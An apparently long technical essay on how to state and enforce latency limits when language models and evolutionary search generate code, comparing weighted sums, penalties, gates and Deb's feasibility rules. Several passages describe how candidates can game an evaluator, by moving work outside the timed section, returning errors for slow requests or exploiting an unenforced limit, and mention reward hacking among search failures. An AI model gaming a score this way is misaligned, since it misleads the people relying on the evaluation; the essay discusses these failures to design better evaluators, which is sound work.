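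The size of the gain is uncertain too. The October paper gives 34% in its text but 20% in its summary table. In December, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 and reported a 60% shorter makespan from another algorithm, which they also describe as O(*n*²). This algorithm begins by comparing every pair of transactions to see which order is faster. However, their results table gives average scores of 2,724.8 for SMF and 4,238.6 for the new algorithm, where higher is better. The new score is 56% higher, so the 60% may refer to the score instead of the makespan. If the score is inversely proportional to the makespan, a 60% higher score means a 37.5% shorter schedule, which is close to the October paper's 34%.

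Even 34% is more than the 2024 study suggests, since that study found SMF within 10% of the best slow methods. The two results may come from different workloads or assumptions. For anyone building an evaluator, the exact figure matters less than the fact that the search found its improvement only after the researchers relaxed the O(*n*) limit. If they had kept the limit in the problem description but not enforced it, the same algorithm could have outscored every scheduler that obeyed it.

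### Work that moves elsewhere

An evaluator may measure time accurately but miss some of the work because the code has moved it outside the timed section. Suppose the shop times only the ranking function. A candidate could leave the database to remove repeated listings. The function's time might fall from 250 ms to 10 ms while the database query takes 200 ms longer, so the customer would save only 40 ms and still wait more than 100 ms. Another candidate could build a large index when the server starts. Requests would be fast, except those that arrive after a restart and have to wait for the index.

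Unlike a timing exploit, neither candidate manipulates the clock. Moving work can also be a good design choice. An index that takes 40 seconds to build is worth having if the server restarts once a month, but not if the shop starts new servers whenever traffic rises.

One of the December tasks may contain a real example. The search had to improve congestion control, which sets how fast computers in a data centre send data. The score rewarded throughput and subtracted points for long queues in the network switch. The best program cut the average queue by 49% with almost the same throughput, mainly because new transfers started at a tenth of the maximum speed.

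Data that the sender holds back waits at the sender instead of in the switch. The score did not include each transfer's total time, so short transfers could have become slower without affecting it. They could also have become faster, since Cheng and colleagues found that starting at full speed caused severe congestion. An evaluator would have to time whole transfers to find out which happened.

### Models trained on passing tests

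A language model can produce slow code even without a search program. One likely reason is how developers train models to program. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes scoring a model's solutions to programming problems by running them against test cases.

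Suppose a model makes four attempts at the shop's ranking function. Two are correct and fast, one is correct and slow, and one is wrong. If passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.75. A common training method compares each attempt with this average:

| Attempt | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 1 | +0.25 |
| Correct and fast | 1 | +0.25 |
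| Correct and slow | 1 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.75 |

Training reinforces a slow solution as strongly as a fast one if both pass the tests. If slow solutions are also simpler and therefore more often correct, the model could learn to write more of them. A time limit on the tests changes this only for programs that exceed it. With a limit of two seconds, a program that takes 1.9 seconds gets the same reward as one that takes 10 ms. On small test inputs, almost any algorithm finishes in time.

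This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. It fits the earlier finding that success on functional tests is a weak predictor of speed. But GPT-6 Astra solved the most exercises in *PerfArena* and also wrote the fastest code, so training for correctness does not prevent a model from writing fast programs. Models learn from large amounts of human code, some of it carefully optimised, and AI companies may reward speed without disclosing it. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, reward only one of them for speed, and compare the running times of their correct solutions.

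### How often searches ignore constraints

In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley also had a language model judge 420 traces, or records of searches of this kind, and sorted the failures into three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime errors | About a third | Code that does not compile or fit the evaluator; exhausted time, memory or other budgets |
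| Search failures | About half | Settling too early on one approach; repeating similar solutions; random or contradictory edits |
| Algorithm failures | Not stated | Misaligned objectives; shallow changes; overfitting; reward hacking |

The researchers classify ignored constraints, such as broken latency SLOs, under "misaligned objectives". They do not give this type's share of failures, and the December paper repeats the classification without shares for any category. If the categories do not overlap, the four types of algorithm failure together make up about a sixth of the failures, so ignored constraints account for at most a sixth, and probably less.

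That figure is a weak guide to how often a search breaks a latency target, because it is a share of failures rather than of all candidates, and some of the tasks had no latency limit. The judge was a language model, and the researchers report no comparison with human judgements. A judge that reads a trace may also miss a violation that nobody measured, such as a scheduler that takes too long to choose its order.

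The classification also splits slow code between categories. A candidate that hits the evaluator's timeout counts as a runtime error, while one that finishes but breaks a latency SLO counts as a misaligned objective. The same inefficient algorithm could fall into either category, depending on the length of the timeout. The shop could get a more useful figure from its own search by recording the latency of every candidate that runs, including those with poor scores. It could then count how many break the 100 ms limit and check whether violations become more common as ranking quality rises, which would mean the search is improving quality at the expense of speed.

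## Stating the target for the evaluator and for the generator

No test can check whether a ranking function is "fast". The shop's target so far, 99% of requests within 100 ms at 200 requests a second, is much better, but two tests based on it can still give opposite results for the same code. With one worker, the version that compares every pair has a p99 latency of 2.5 ms if the measurement covers only the function, and close to 250 ms if it also includes the wait for the worker. A complete target specifies details such as what to time, so that two people who build the test separately would accept and reject the same candidates.

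### What a complete target contains

The table completes the shop's target. All its values are illustrative.

| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Which percentiles? | 99% of requests within 100 ms and 99.9% within 200 ms |
| Where does the clock start and stop? | From the request's arrival at the server until the full answer leaves it, including waiting |
| What load? | 200 requests a second for ten minutes |
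| Which inputs? | New lists in every run: 99.5% with 500 products, 0.5% with 5,000 |
| Which machine? | One server of the type used in production, with four workers and no other programs running |
| Cold or warm start? | The server must be ready within 30 seconds of starting; the latency limits apply from then on |
| How many misses? | The limits hold in every one-minute window; errors, timeouts and wrong rankings count as misses |

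The target also includes a p99.9 limit because a p99 limit does not restrict the slowest 1% of requests. With four workers, the version that compares every pair would probably meet the 100 ms p99 limit, but customers with long lists would wait 250 ms every time. This version fails the p99.9 limit, which allows only 0.1% of requests to take longer than 200 ms.

The length of the measurement window matters because late requests tend to cluster. At 200 requests a second, the shop receives 17.28 million requests a day, and a p99 limit over the whole day allows 172,800 of them to be late. The server could stop answering for 14 minutes and still meet the limit. With one-minute windows, at most 120 of 12,000 requests can be late. But if the windows are very short, a few unlucky requests can determine the result.

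Failed requests have to count as misses, or a candidate could improve its p99 latency by returning errors for requests that would be slow. For example, a function that returned an error for every list over 1,000 products would never have a slow request.

Programs are often slower just after they start, while their caches are empty and some language runtimes are still compiling the code. If the evaluator ignores this period, a candidate can move any amount of work into it. The shop therefore limits the start-up time separately.

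Someone then has to turn the target into a program that runs the test. *ContextCov* (2026) automates this step for the rules that developers write in instruction files for coding agents. It sorts the rules by type, has a language model write a Python check for each, and tests the check before accepting it. The finished checks run without a model and cover, for example, forbidden dependencies between parts of a program. For architectural rules that need judgement, the system writes guidance for a reviewer instead of code. A rule such as "keep responses fast" would be hard to convert, because the model would have to invent the percentile, the load and the inputs. With the shop's table, a model could draft the load test, though a person should still check where it starts timing.

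### Absolute, relative, growth and budget limits

The 100 ms limit is absolute. An absolute limit suits code that a person or another program is waiting on, because the length of the wait matters, not how the code compares with other code. But whether the code meets the limit depends on the machine. A limit that works on the production server may reject every candidate on a developer's laptop, and a limit loose enough for the laptop may let slow code through on the server.

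A relative limit compares the candidate with a baseline on the same machine, for instance "at most 5% slower than the current version". It suits changes to a program that is already fast enough, and it is less sensitive to hardware differences because both versions run under the same conditions. But the limit is worthless if the baseline is slow, and the baseline has to stay fixed. If each new version may be 5% slower than the last, ten changes can make the program 63% slower (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without any of them exceeding the limit.

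A ratio between running times can also be misleading under load. With one worker, the version that compares every pair keeps the worker busy for about 750 ms of every second. A version that takes 1.4 times as long would need about 1,050 ms of work per second, so the backlog and the waiting time would grow for as long as the load lasted.

A limit on growth restricts how quickly the running time may rise with the size of the input. It is useful when inputs will grow larger than any the team can test today, or when the code will run on unknown machines. No test can confirm a growth rate such as "O(*n* log *n*)", because it describes what happens as *n* grows without bound, so an evaluator needs a version with numbers. Sorting 5,000 products takes about 14 times as many steps as sorting 500, so the shop could allow the function to take at most 20 times as long for the longer list, leaving some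 room for noise. A function that compares every pair of products would take about 100 times as long and fail.

This limit does not restrict the running time at any one size. A function that takes a millisecond per product would pass, although an ordinary request would take half a second. Fixed overhead can also hide the growth. If every call includes 50 ms of set-up, the version that compares every pair goes from 52.5 ms to 300 ms, less than six times as long, and passes. The evaluator should therefore time an empty list first and subtract the result.

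The fourth form gives the function a share of a larger time budget. Suppose the shop wants to deliver 99% of its pages within 300 ms and allots 120 ms to the database, 100 ms to the ranking and 80 ms to building the page. If each step keeps to its share for 99% of requests, the whole page may still be late more than 1% of the time. A page can only be late if at least one step exceeds its share, so

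share of late pages ≤ 1% + 1% + 1% = 3%.

To guarantee 1% for the page, the shop would have to allow each step only a third of a percent. This is often stricter than necessary, because one step may finish early and make up for a slow one. But the shop can only find out whether it is by timing whole pages.

The shop can combine these forms. It would use the absolute limits to accept or reject a candidate, add the growth limit because its catalogue is getting longer, and run a relative check on developers' laptops to catch slowdowns early. If even a carefully written ranking function cannot meet the absolute limits on the production server, the shop should change the target or the hardware before it starts a search.

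### Asking for speed in the prompt

The generator can also be given the target, which takes only one more sentence in the prompt. To test the effect of such a sentence, Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RobuNFR*, gave four models small Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval (164 tasks, which Pereira also used) and MBPP (427 tasks), with and without a non-functional requirement. They worded each requirement in ten ways, such as "Optimize for performance" and "Aim for high-performance execution".

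Asking for performance in the prompt can help, but it can also lead to incorrect code. In one task, the function has to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Without a performance requirement, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a loop over all *n*-digit numbers, which timed out when *n* was 18. When the prompt began with "Optimize for performance", the model replaced the loop with an incorrect formula. With "Keep performance in mind", it wrote the correct formula.

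Across all tasks, the effect on running time was inconsistent. The table gives the average time to run a task's tests, in milliseconds.

| Model | HumanEval: no requirement | HumanEval: performance prompts | MBPP: no requirement | MBPP: performance prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 112.6 | 63.5 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 74.3 | 37.2 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.1 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 34.6 |
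| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.3 | 98.4 | 34.4 | 37.2 |

The code became faster in five of the eight comparisons and slower in three. Even the large improvements are hard to attribute to the request for speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's code ran 38% faster on HumanEval with performance prompts, but it also ran 23% faster when the prompts asked for readable code. Some averages varied a great deal between wordings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, the standard deviation was 48 ms without a requirement and 34 ms with performance prompts.

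Lin and colleagues report that adding non-functional requirements to prompts lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 39%. The largest drop came from prompts about error handling, where models added exceptions that the tests did not expect. With performance prompts, the largest drop was 6.8%, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on HumanEval fell from 89.4% to 83.3%. GPT-4o's success rate fell by at most 1.4%.

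The researchers treat their ten wordings as equivalent, but "Ensure minimal resource consumption" and "Emphasize speed and efficiency" can call for different code. The lookup table that fixes the shop's ranking function saves time but uses more memory, so a model told to minimise resources might reasonably avoid it. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from prompts that ask for different things, which is another reason to name latency explicitly.

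The timing of the request also matters. Lin and colleagues compared a single prompt containing both the task and the requirement with a two-step process in which the model first writes the code and is then asked to improve its performance. The HumanEval results below are averages over six model versions.

| Process | Correct solutions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No performance requirement | 84.6% | 84.0 ms |
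| Task and requirement in one prompt | 81.3% | 69.0 ms |
| Code first, then a request to improve it | 77.0% | 78.4 ms |

The single prompt did better on both measures. On MBPP, it again produced more correct code than the two-step process, but the running times did not differ significantly. In the second step, the model saw its earlier code but not how long that code took to run, so it had to guess which part was slow. The experiment is evidence against asking for a revision without timing measurements, but it does not apply to a revision based on a load test.

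All these models are several generations old, and current ones may lose less correctness. The tasks also test latency poorly, because they run one small function at a time and no request has to wait for a free worker.

### Adding detail to the requirement

In a newer experiment on whether more detail helps, Pereira gave GPT-5.4 a performance requirement in three forms: one line, a detailed paragraph, and the same details as JSON, a structured data format. The details include the purpose of the requirement, a few rules for the code, and conditions for meeting it. They follow ISO/IEC 25010, which divides performance efficiency into aspects such as time behaviour and use of resources. The standard does not set limits for these aspects, so a team has to supply its own.

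Each row in the table is an average over ten wordings of the requirement, except the first row, which had no requirement. The extended tests check the same tasks with more inputs.

| Requirement in the prompt | Correct | Correct on extended tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 83.4% | 0.06 s |
| One line | 93.1% | 82.8% | 0.04 s |
| Detailed paragraph | 94.5% | 82.4% | 0.08 s |
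| Same details as JSON | 93.4% | 81.8% | 0.08 s |

Correctness hardly changed, and none of the differences from the one-line prompt were significant. Asking a current model for performance on small tasks therefore seems to reduce correctness little, if at all.

The measured doubling in run time when detailed requirements replace a single line is probably an artefact. Pereira collected the one-line results in April and May and the others in June, and treats the times as indicative only. The shift was also suspiciously uniform, with the effect size at its maximum because times rose on practically every task. With the error-handling requirement, they fell just as uniformly. A change in the test set-up could shift the times on every task, whereas a change in the code's algorithms would affect some tasks much more than others.

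The paragraph and JSON versions come from the same batch, so their times are easier to compare, and those times did not differ significantly. A team can therefore use whichever format suits its tools. With the detailed versions, the number of style warnings in the code varied less between wordings. Correctness also varied less, but that difference was not significant.

None of this tests the kind of target in the shop's table. The prompts in *RobuNFR* ask for speed in general and contain no time limit, request rate or description of the inputs. A description of the inputs may be the most useful of these to a model. "One list in 200 has 5,000 products" gives a programmer a concrete reason not to compare every pair, whereas a percentile doesn't indicate which algorithm to choose. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test.

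### Asking for speed in existing projects

*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) combines a literature review, two workshops and an experiment at Linköping University. Most of the 109 papers reviewed dealt with security, performance or maintainability. The 15 workshop participants, from seven organisations, were more concerned about maintainability and readability, particularly in large and old codebases. Three of the participants also co-wrote the study.

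In the experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o tried to fix 300 real bugs in Python projects. Only 17 of the bugs were fixed by all three models. For each of these 17, each model then received its own fix and a request to improve one quality: maintainability, security, running time or memory use. The requests about maintainability and security included findings from an automatic code checker. The request about running time stated the goal but included no measured times.

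The tests ran about as fast when the researchers asked for something else as when they asked for speed. When they asked for speed, all ten of GPT-4o's new fixes that still solved the bug ran their tests faster than before, as did 14 of Claude's 16. DeepSeek's results were mixed, with five fixes slower than before. The table shows some of the times, in seconds.

| Bug and model | Original fix | Asked for maintainability | Asked for speed | Asked for less memory |
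|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django 11039, GPT-4o | 38.8 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Django 14382, GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| Django 11039, DeepSeek | 14.8 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Django 11099, DeepSeek | 11.1 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| Django 16046, Claude | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The request for speed therefore cannot explain the improvement. Any second attempt may have changed the code in a similar way, but the results within each row agree so closely that a change in the state of the test laptop between the first and later measurements seems more likely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to time the original fixes again alongside the new ones.

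The requests also broke some working code. When GPT-4o was asked to make its 17 correct fixes faster, only ten of the new versions still solved the bug, and only two did when it was asked to make them more secure. Part of this loss is unrelated to the quality requirements, because the models had to return their changes in a strict format and many of the changes could not be applied to the project. Sun and colleagues conclude that prompting is an unstable way to improve quality. Their data support this for correctness but provide little evidence about speed in either direction.

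### When requirements accumulate

A team might respond by adding more instructions, such as which database to use and how to organise the code. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, COLM 2026) examines what happens as such requirements accumulate, but it concerns the structure of the code and includes no latency target.

Agents had to build the server side of a web application from scratch. Every version had to provide the same 19 operations on articles, comments, users and the like, and was tested with the same 291 checks. Only the structural requirements varied: a layered architecture, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. Ten combinations of these requirements in each of eight web frameworks gave 80 tasks.

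Eight pairings of agent and model passed more than half the checks without these requirements. When all the requirements applied, their average pass rate fell by 30 percentage points, with individual losses ranging from 14 to 45 points. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the pass rate by 19 points on average, and requiring the layered architecture lowered it by 9, while the choice of library made almost no difference.

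Runs that broke a structural rule scored zero, but this penalty accounts for little of the decline. Without it, the average loss would still have been 28 points. The agents mostly followed the instructions but produced applications that did not work properly, often because of faulty database code.

The researchers also created 20 tasks by removing features from existing versions of the application and asking agents to reimplement them. The best result was 55%, from GPT-5.2. The results show that the difficulty is not limited to new projects, but the tasks had no version without structural requirements, so the results cannot show how much of the difficulty those requirements cause.

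Connecting an application to a database is extra work that can fail in new ways, whereas a latency target may require no extra components, so the 30-point drop should not be read as the effect of adding a latency target. The result is more relevant to how a team words its target. "Answer within 100 ms" leaves the solution open, while "use a cache, a job queue and a second database" adds the kind of work that went wrong here. Unless the team needs those components for another reason, it should state the limit and let the generator choose how to meet it.

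### Measured times and profiles as feedback

After a load test, the evaluator can return, along with its verdict, the latency for each list size or a profile, which records how much time the program spent in each part of its code. A prompt that merely asks for speed does not contain this information. Suppose a profile of the ranking function shows that a list of 5,000 products takes 250 ms, of which 247 ms go into finding repeats. Making the rest of the function twice as fast would save only 1.5 ms, so the time can fall below 100 ms only if the search for repeats changes.

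A profile of the function misses the time requests spend waiting. With one worker, an ordinary request that takes 200 ms may show only 2.5 ms of work, so a model given only the profile would have no evidence of the delay. The feedback should therefore combine the profile with load test results, such as "ordinary requests wait up to 250 ms behind long lists".

There is some evidence that measurements help. The agent that Garg and colleagues tested fixed far more performance bugs when it could benchmark its own fixes. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), similarly concludes that models correct their own work well when they have reliable outside feedback. The experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues do not contradict this, because they gave the models no measured times. But their tasks and models differ too much from Garg's for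 a comparison to show how much better measurements are than instructions.

There is a further complication, which is that feedback usually comes with extra attempts. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found that few gave the technique and its baseline the same amount of computation. The natural baseline is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* separate candidates and the evaluator keeps the best one. Suppose each attempt at the ranking function has a 30% chance of meeting the target. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

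1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%.

A feedback loop that uses eight model calls would have to beat 94%, not 30%, to show that the feedback itself is useful.

Kadam then ran 66 published techniques for improving readability, efficiency or security on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved their intended quality compared with a single attempt. Only one was clearly better than best-of-*n*, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse. This is a strong reason to doubt gains reported without an equal budget. It is weaker evidence about profiler feedback, since most techniques for readability or security don't need a profile, and a larger model might make better use of one.

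For about half of the efficiency techniques, the code ran faster but did not execute fewer machine instructions. The speedup can be real, because a program can also save time by accessing memory in a better order or running several operations at once. It can also be measurement noise, which affects running times much more than instruction counts. When a candidate runs faster without executing fewer instructions, the shop should time it again alongside the previous version before sending the result back to the model, because otherwise the next round may build on an improvement that doesn't exist.

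## Putting the target into the score

The shop can make its latency limit part of the score in several ways. To compare them, suppose the search has found three correct ranking functions and only the 100 ms limit on p99 latency applies. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and the functions' numbers are illustrative.

| Candidate | Ranking quality | p99 latency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 ms |
| B | 0.78 | 130 ms |
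| C | 0.74 | 98 ms |

The shop should choose C, which has the better rankings of the two candidates that meet the limit. Several common scoring rules lead to a different choice. *Large Language Model Assisted Automated Algorithm Generation and Evolution via Meta-black-box optimization* (2025) lists penalty functions, the feasibility rule and multi-objective methods among the traditional ways of handling constraints in evolutionary search. Language-model searches also use weighted sums and pass-or-fail gates. The table applies each of these rules to the three candidates.

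| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | B |
| Weighted sum, latency in seconds | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.825 | B |
| Weighted sum, latency in multiples of the limit | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.623 | A |
| Small penalty (*k* = 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 | B |
| Larger penalty (*k* = 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | C |
| Pass-or-fail gate | 0.70 | 0 | 0.74 | C |
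| Deb's feasibility rules | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.74 | C |
| Pareto front | Kept | Kept | Kept | None |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum adds quality and speed together. The version in the table is

score = 0.5 × *Q* + 0.5 / (1 + *L*),

where *Q* is the quality and *L* the p99 latency. With *L* in seconds, going from C's 98 ms to B's 130 ms costs 0.013, while B's better rankings add 0.020, so B wins. The number 100 appears nowhere in the formula, and crossing the limit costs no more than any other small delay.

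The result also depends on the unit used for latency. If the shop measures latency in multiples of the limit (0.8 for A, 1.3 for B, 0.98 for C), speed counts for much more and A wins. The shop then gives up ranking quality to be 18 ms faster than C, which already meets the limit.

A simpler weighted sum, *Q* − *λL*, subtracts a fixed penalty *λ* for every millisecond. C beats A if *λ* is below 0.04/18 ≈ 0.0022 and beats B if *λ* is above 0.04/32 ≈ 0.0013, so any value in between works. But the shop can calculate this range only after it has seen the candidates, and sometimes no value works. If C had a quality of 0.72, *λ* would have to be below 0.0011 for C to beat A and above 0.0019 for C to beat B. No value meets both conditions, so A or B would always score higher than C, even though C would still be the best candidate within the limit.

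Weighted sums suit problems where the two aims can be exchanged at a known rate, for example when both have a cost in money. A latency limit doesn't allow that exchange, because an answer after 130 ms is too late however good it is.

### The table-reordering score

In their October study, Cheng and colleagues used a weighted sum of this kind to speed up database queries that send every row of a table to a language model. If a row's text begins like the previous row's, the server can reuse some of its earlier work, and the proportion it can reuse is the hit rate. A reordering program raises the hit rate by rearranging the rows, and the columns within each row, before they reach the model. A table with *n* rows and *m* columns has *n*! × (*m*!)ⁿ possible arrangements, far too many to try.

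The best published program looks for the value whose reuse would save the most work, groups the rows that contain it, and repeats this within the groups. It achieves a good hit rate but spends much of its time counting the same values again. The researchers scored new versions by

score = 0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 / (1 + runtime),

where runtime is the time the reordering itself takes. After 100 rounds, OpenEvolve had found a program that reused its counts and ran about three times as fast with a similar hit rate.

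The paper does not give the unit of runtime, but it is probably seconds, because in the December study Cheng and colleagues mention a candidate for the same task that hit a 600-second timeout and a repaired version that took 2.6 seconds. They changed the weights to 0.95 for the hit rate and 0.05 for runtime, although the text still calls them equal. The next table uses seconds and shows how much the hit rate must rise to offset a tenfold slowdown.

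| Slowdown | Loss of score, October weights | Rise in hit rate that repays it, October | Rise in hit rate that repays it, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s to 10 s | 0.205 | 0.409 | 0.022 |
| 10 s to 100 s | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| 100 s to 1,000 s | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |

The slower a program already is, the less a further slowdown lowers its score. With the October weights, a program that goes from 10 to 100 seconds loses 0.5/11 − 0.5/101 = 0.041, which a rise in hit rate from 0.60 to 0.681 offsets. With the December weights, a rise of less than half a percentage point offsets the same slowdown.

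The researchers' blog post on this task, *Optimizing LLM Queries over Relational Workloads*, describes the aim as matching the published program's hit rate, but the scoring formula does not enforce that constraint. A program could have lost some of the hit rate and still scored higher by running faster. The final program kept a similar hit rate, so the omission caused no harm here.

Total time, including the reordering, would have been a better score for this task, because a higher hit rate is useful mainly for the time it saves. Suppose the language model's working time falls in proportion to the hit rate. Slowing the reordering from 10 to 100 seconds adds 90 seconds, and a rise of 0.081 in the hit rate saves more than that only if the model would need more than about 1,100 seconds without any reuse (90/0.081). If the model would need five minutes, the same rise saves only 24 seconds. Scoring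 by total time also avoids the need to choose weights, and no fixed pair of weights can be right for both small and large tables.

### Equal weights for expert placement

Cheng and colleagues ran into the weighting problem again when they evolved programs that spread a model's experts over several processors. These programs copy the busiest experts and assign the copies to processors. The programs have to run again whenever the load shifts, so the researchers wanted them to be fast as well as to balance the load. OpenEvolve needed a single score, so they averaged the two measures with equal weights, but they write that they "struggled" to decide how much each should count.

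The starting program, published by DeepSeek, took about 540 ms. It used a Python loop to assign each expert to the least busy processor. An unreleased program from a leading AI company took 19.6 ms. The evolved program took 3.7 ms because it assigned the sorted experts to processors in a zigzag, from the first to the last and back again, using operations that handle all the experts at once.

All three programs balanced the load equally well, with the average processor carrying 66% of the load of the busiest one. The evolved program was therefore faster without sacrificing balance. The choice of weights made little difference to the final comparison, though it would have mattered if the fastest program had spread the load less evenly.

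The December figures differ. Cheng and colleagues report 693 ms for DeepSeek's program, 19.5 ms for the unreleased one, and 1.51 ms for the best new one, which came from ShinkaEvolve. It is unclear why DeepSeek's program became 28% slower while the unreleased one hardly changed, though the researchers note that running times in this task depend on the hardware and that they had to isolate the experiments from each other.

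A limit on running time would have removed the need to weight speed against balance. If the load shifts every ten minutes, a program that takes 19.6 ms is busy for 0.003% of the time, and cutting this to 3.7 ms gains almost nothing. With a 20 ms limit and balance as the only objective, only better balance would have raised the score of a program that met the limit.

### Penalties

A penalty leaves the score unchanged up to the limit and lowers it beyond:

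score = *Q* − *k* × max(0, *L*/100 ms − 1).

B is 30% over the limit and loses 0.3*k*. Its quality is 0.04 higher than C's, so C wins only if *k* exceeds 0.04/0.3 ≈ 0.133. This threshold applies if the shop subtracts the penalty from quality alone. If the shop subtracts it from the weighted sum in seconds, B's lead is only 0.007, and a *k* of 0.024 is enough for C to win.

Either threshold works only for B. Another candidate with a quality of 0.78 and a p99 latency of 101 ms is 1% over the limit, and *k* would have to exceed 4 to put it behind C. A candidate can break the limit by so little that the penalty does not outweigh its better rankings, however large the shop makes *k*. The shop can prevent this by also subtracting a fixed 1 from every candidate that misses the limit. Since quality never exceeds 1, no such candidate can then score higher than one that meets the limit.

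Penalties are common in research on solvers, programs that search for solutions to mathematical problems. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) uses a standard penalty called PAR-2, which counts a run that times out as if it had taken twice the time limit. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds, and one program solves nine problems in 5 seconds each but times out on the tenth. Its average is (45 + 120)/10 = 16.5 seconds, which is a better score than that of a program that solves all ten in 20 seconds each. That ranking may be acceptable for comparing solvers overall, but it would be wrong for a hard deadline.

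### Pass-or-fail gates

With a gate, a candidate's score is its quality if it meets the limit and zero otherwise. B scores zero and C wins, and the shop doesn't have to choose any weights.

Many search programs already use a timeout as a gate. *BiFE* (2026), which searches for rules that help a solver choose where to split a problem, gives the lowest possible score to any rule that runs for more than 30 seconds. Its evaluator also measures how long the solver takes with each rule, so a rule that slows the solver down scores worse even if it finishes within the limit.

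In the spot-instance study, Cheng and colleagues used deadlines as a pass/fail test and ranked the policies that passed by how much money they saved. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares each job's progress with an even schedule. A job that falls behind must take any machine it can get, including a cheap one that may disappear minutes later. Every change of machine requires set-up time, so a job can switch repeatedly and make little progress.

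OpenEvolve started from a simpler policy and ran for 400 rounds, which took five hours and cost less than $20. The best policy, from round 389, tracks how stable the cheap machines have recently been. If they are unstable and the job has time to spare, it waits. If time is short, it moves the job to an ordinary machine. In the simulator, this policy met all deadlines, as the gate required, and saved on average 7% more than Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads.

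In December, Cheng and colleagues reported an average gain of 6% and a maximum of 35% from another open-source search program, GEPA. They tested three search programs with two language models each, running each pairing three times for 100 rounds and averaging the results. The gate ensured that valid policies met their deadlines, but only GEPA's policies were cheaper on average than Uniform Progress. With OpenEvolve and GPT-5, the average cost was 112.7 on the paper's scale, against 101.7 for Uniform Progress and 95.7 for GEPA's best pairing.

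Gates also tend to produce candidates that barely pass, because staying further below the limit brings no benefit. In another October task, the search compressed a language model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. The score combined accuracy and size, and versions above 2.5 bits per number scored zero. The final version used 2.49 bits. Such a narrow margin is harmless for size, which doesn't change between measurements. But latency varies between runs, so a candidate like C, at 98 ms, could pass once and fail the next time. The shop needs a safety margin based on how much its latency measurements vary.

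### When every candidate misses the limit

The main objection to gates is that they don't guide a search when every candidate fails. Suppose the search starts with the version that compares every pair, which has a p99 latency of about 250 ms on one worker. An improved version takes 130 ms and a much worse one takes 2,000 ms. All three score zero, so the search is no more likely to build on the 130 ms version, even though it is nearly fast enough.

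Discarding partial improvements can slow the search considerably. Suppose the code needs two separate improvements to get below 100 ms, and the model has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each in each attempt. A search that keeps whichever improvement comes first needs about 15 attempts on average, while one that returns to the original program every time needs about 100, because the model has to find both in the same attempt.

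Candidates that miss the limit are not all equally bad, though, and the evaluator can rank them by how far they miss it. Kalyanmoy Deb, an engineer who works on evolutionary search, proposed three rules for this in 2000:

- A candidate that meets the limit beats one that does not.
- If both candidates meet the limit, the one with the higher quality wins.
- If neither meets it, the one that exceeds it by less wins.

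The shop can express these rules as a single score. A candidate within the limit scores *Q*, and any other scores −*v*, where *v* = *L*/100 ms − 1. B then scores −0.3 and the original program −1.5, so the search can rank B higher for being closer to the target. A and C still score higher than both.

OpenEvolve lets users supply their own functions for deciding which candidates to admit and when a new one should replace an old one. The example in its documentation compares only the combined score, so a user who wants Deb's rules has to write them into the score or the replacement function.

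These rules also have a weakness, because they ignore quality until a candidate meets the limit. A useless function that returns the products in the order they arrived might take 1 ms and have a quality of 0.30. It would outrank B, and if nothing else met the limit, the search might build on it and lose the ideas that let B rank products well. Among candidates that miss the limit, one with a quality of 0.40 and a latency of 120 ms would also outrank B. The search can reduce this risk by reserving some of its database for candidates that rank products well but are slightly too slow.

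The full score also needs a place for incorrect candidates, whose speed means nothing. One possible scheme keeps the three groups apart:

| Candidate | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output on some tests | −2 + share of tests passed | −2 to −1 |
| Correct but too slow | −*v*/(1 + *v*) | −1 to 0 |
| Correct and within the limit | *Q* | 0 to 1 |

B scores −0.23 and the original program −0.60. If the evaluator stops a run at ten seconds, it can count the latency as ten seconds, for a score of −0.99. With several limits, such as the shop's additional p99.9 limit, *v* can be the sum of the relative excesses.

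Ranking slow candidates helps the search, but it must not affect which code the shop accepts. If a search ends without a candidate that meets the limit, the highest-scoring candidate is one that breaks it. The evaluator should then report no solution instead of returning that candidate.

### Direction from feedback

A language model can also use a candidate's measured latencies as guidance, even when the candidate scores zero. But they help only if the search shows the model that candidate again, which won't happen if the search never selects candidates that score zero.

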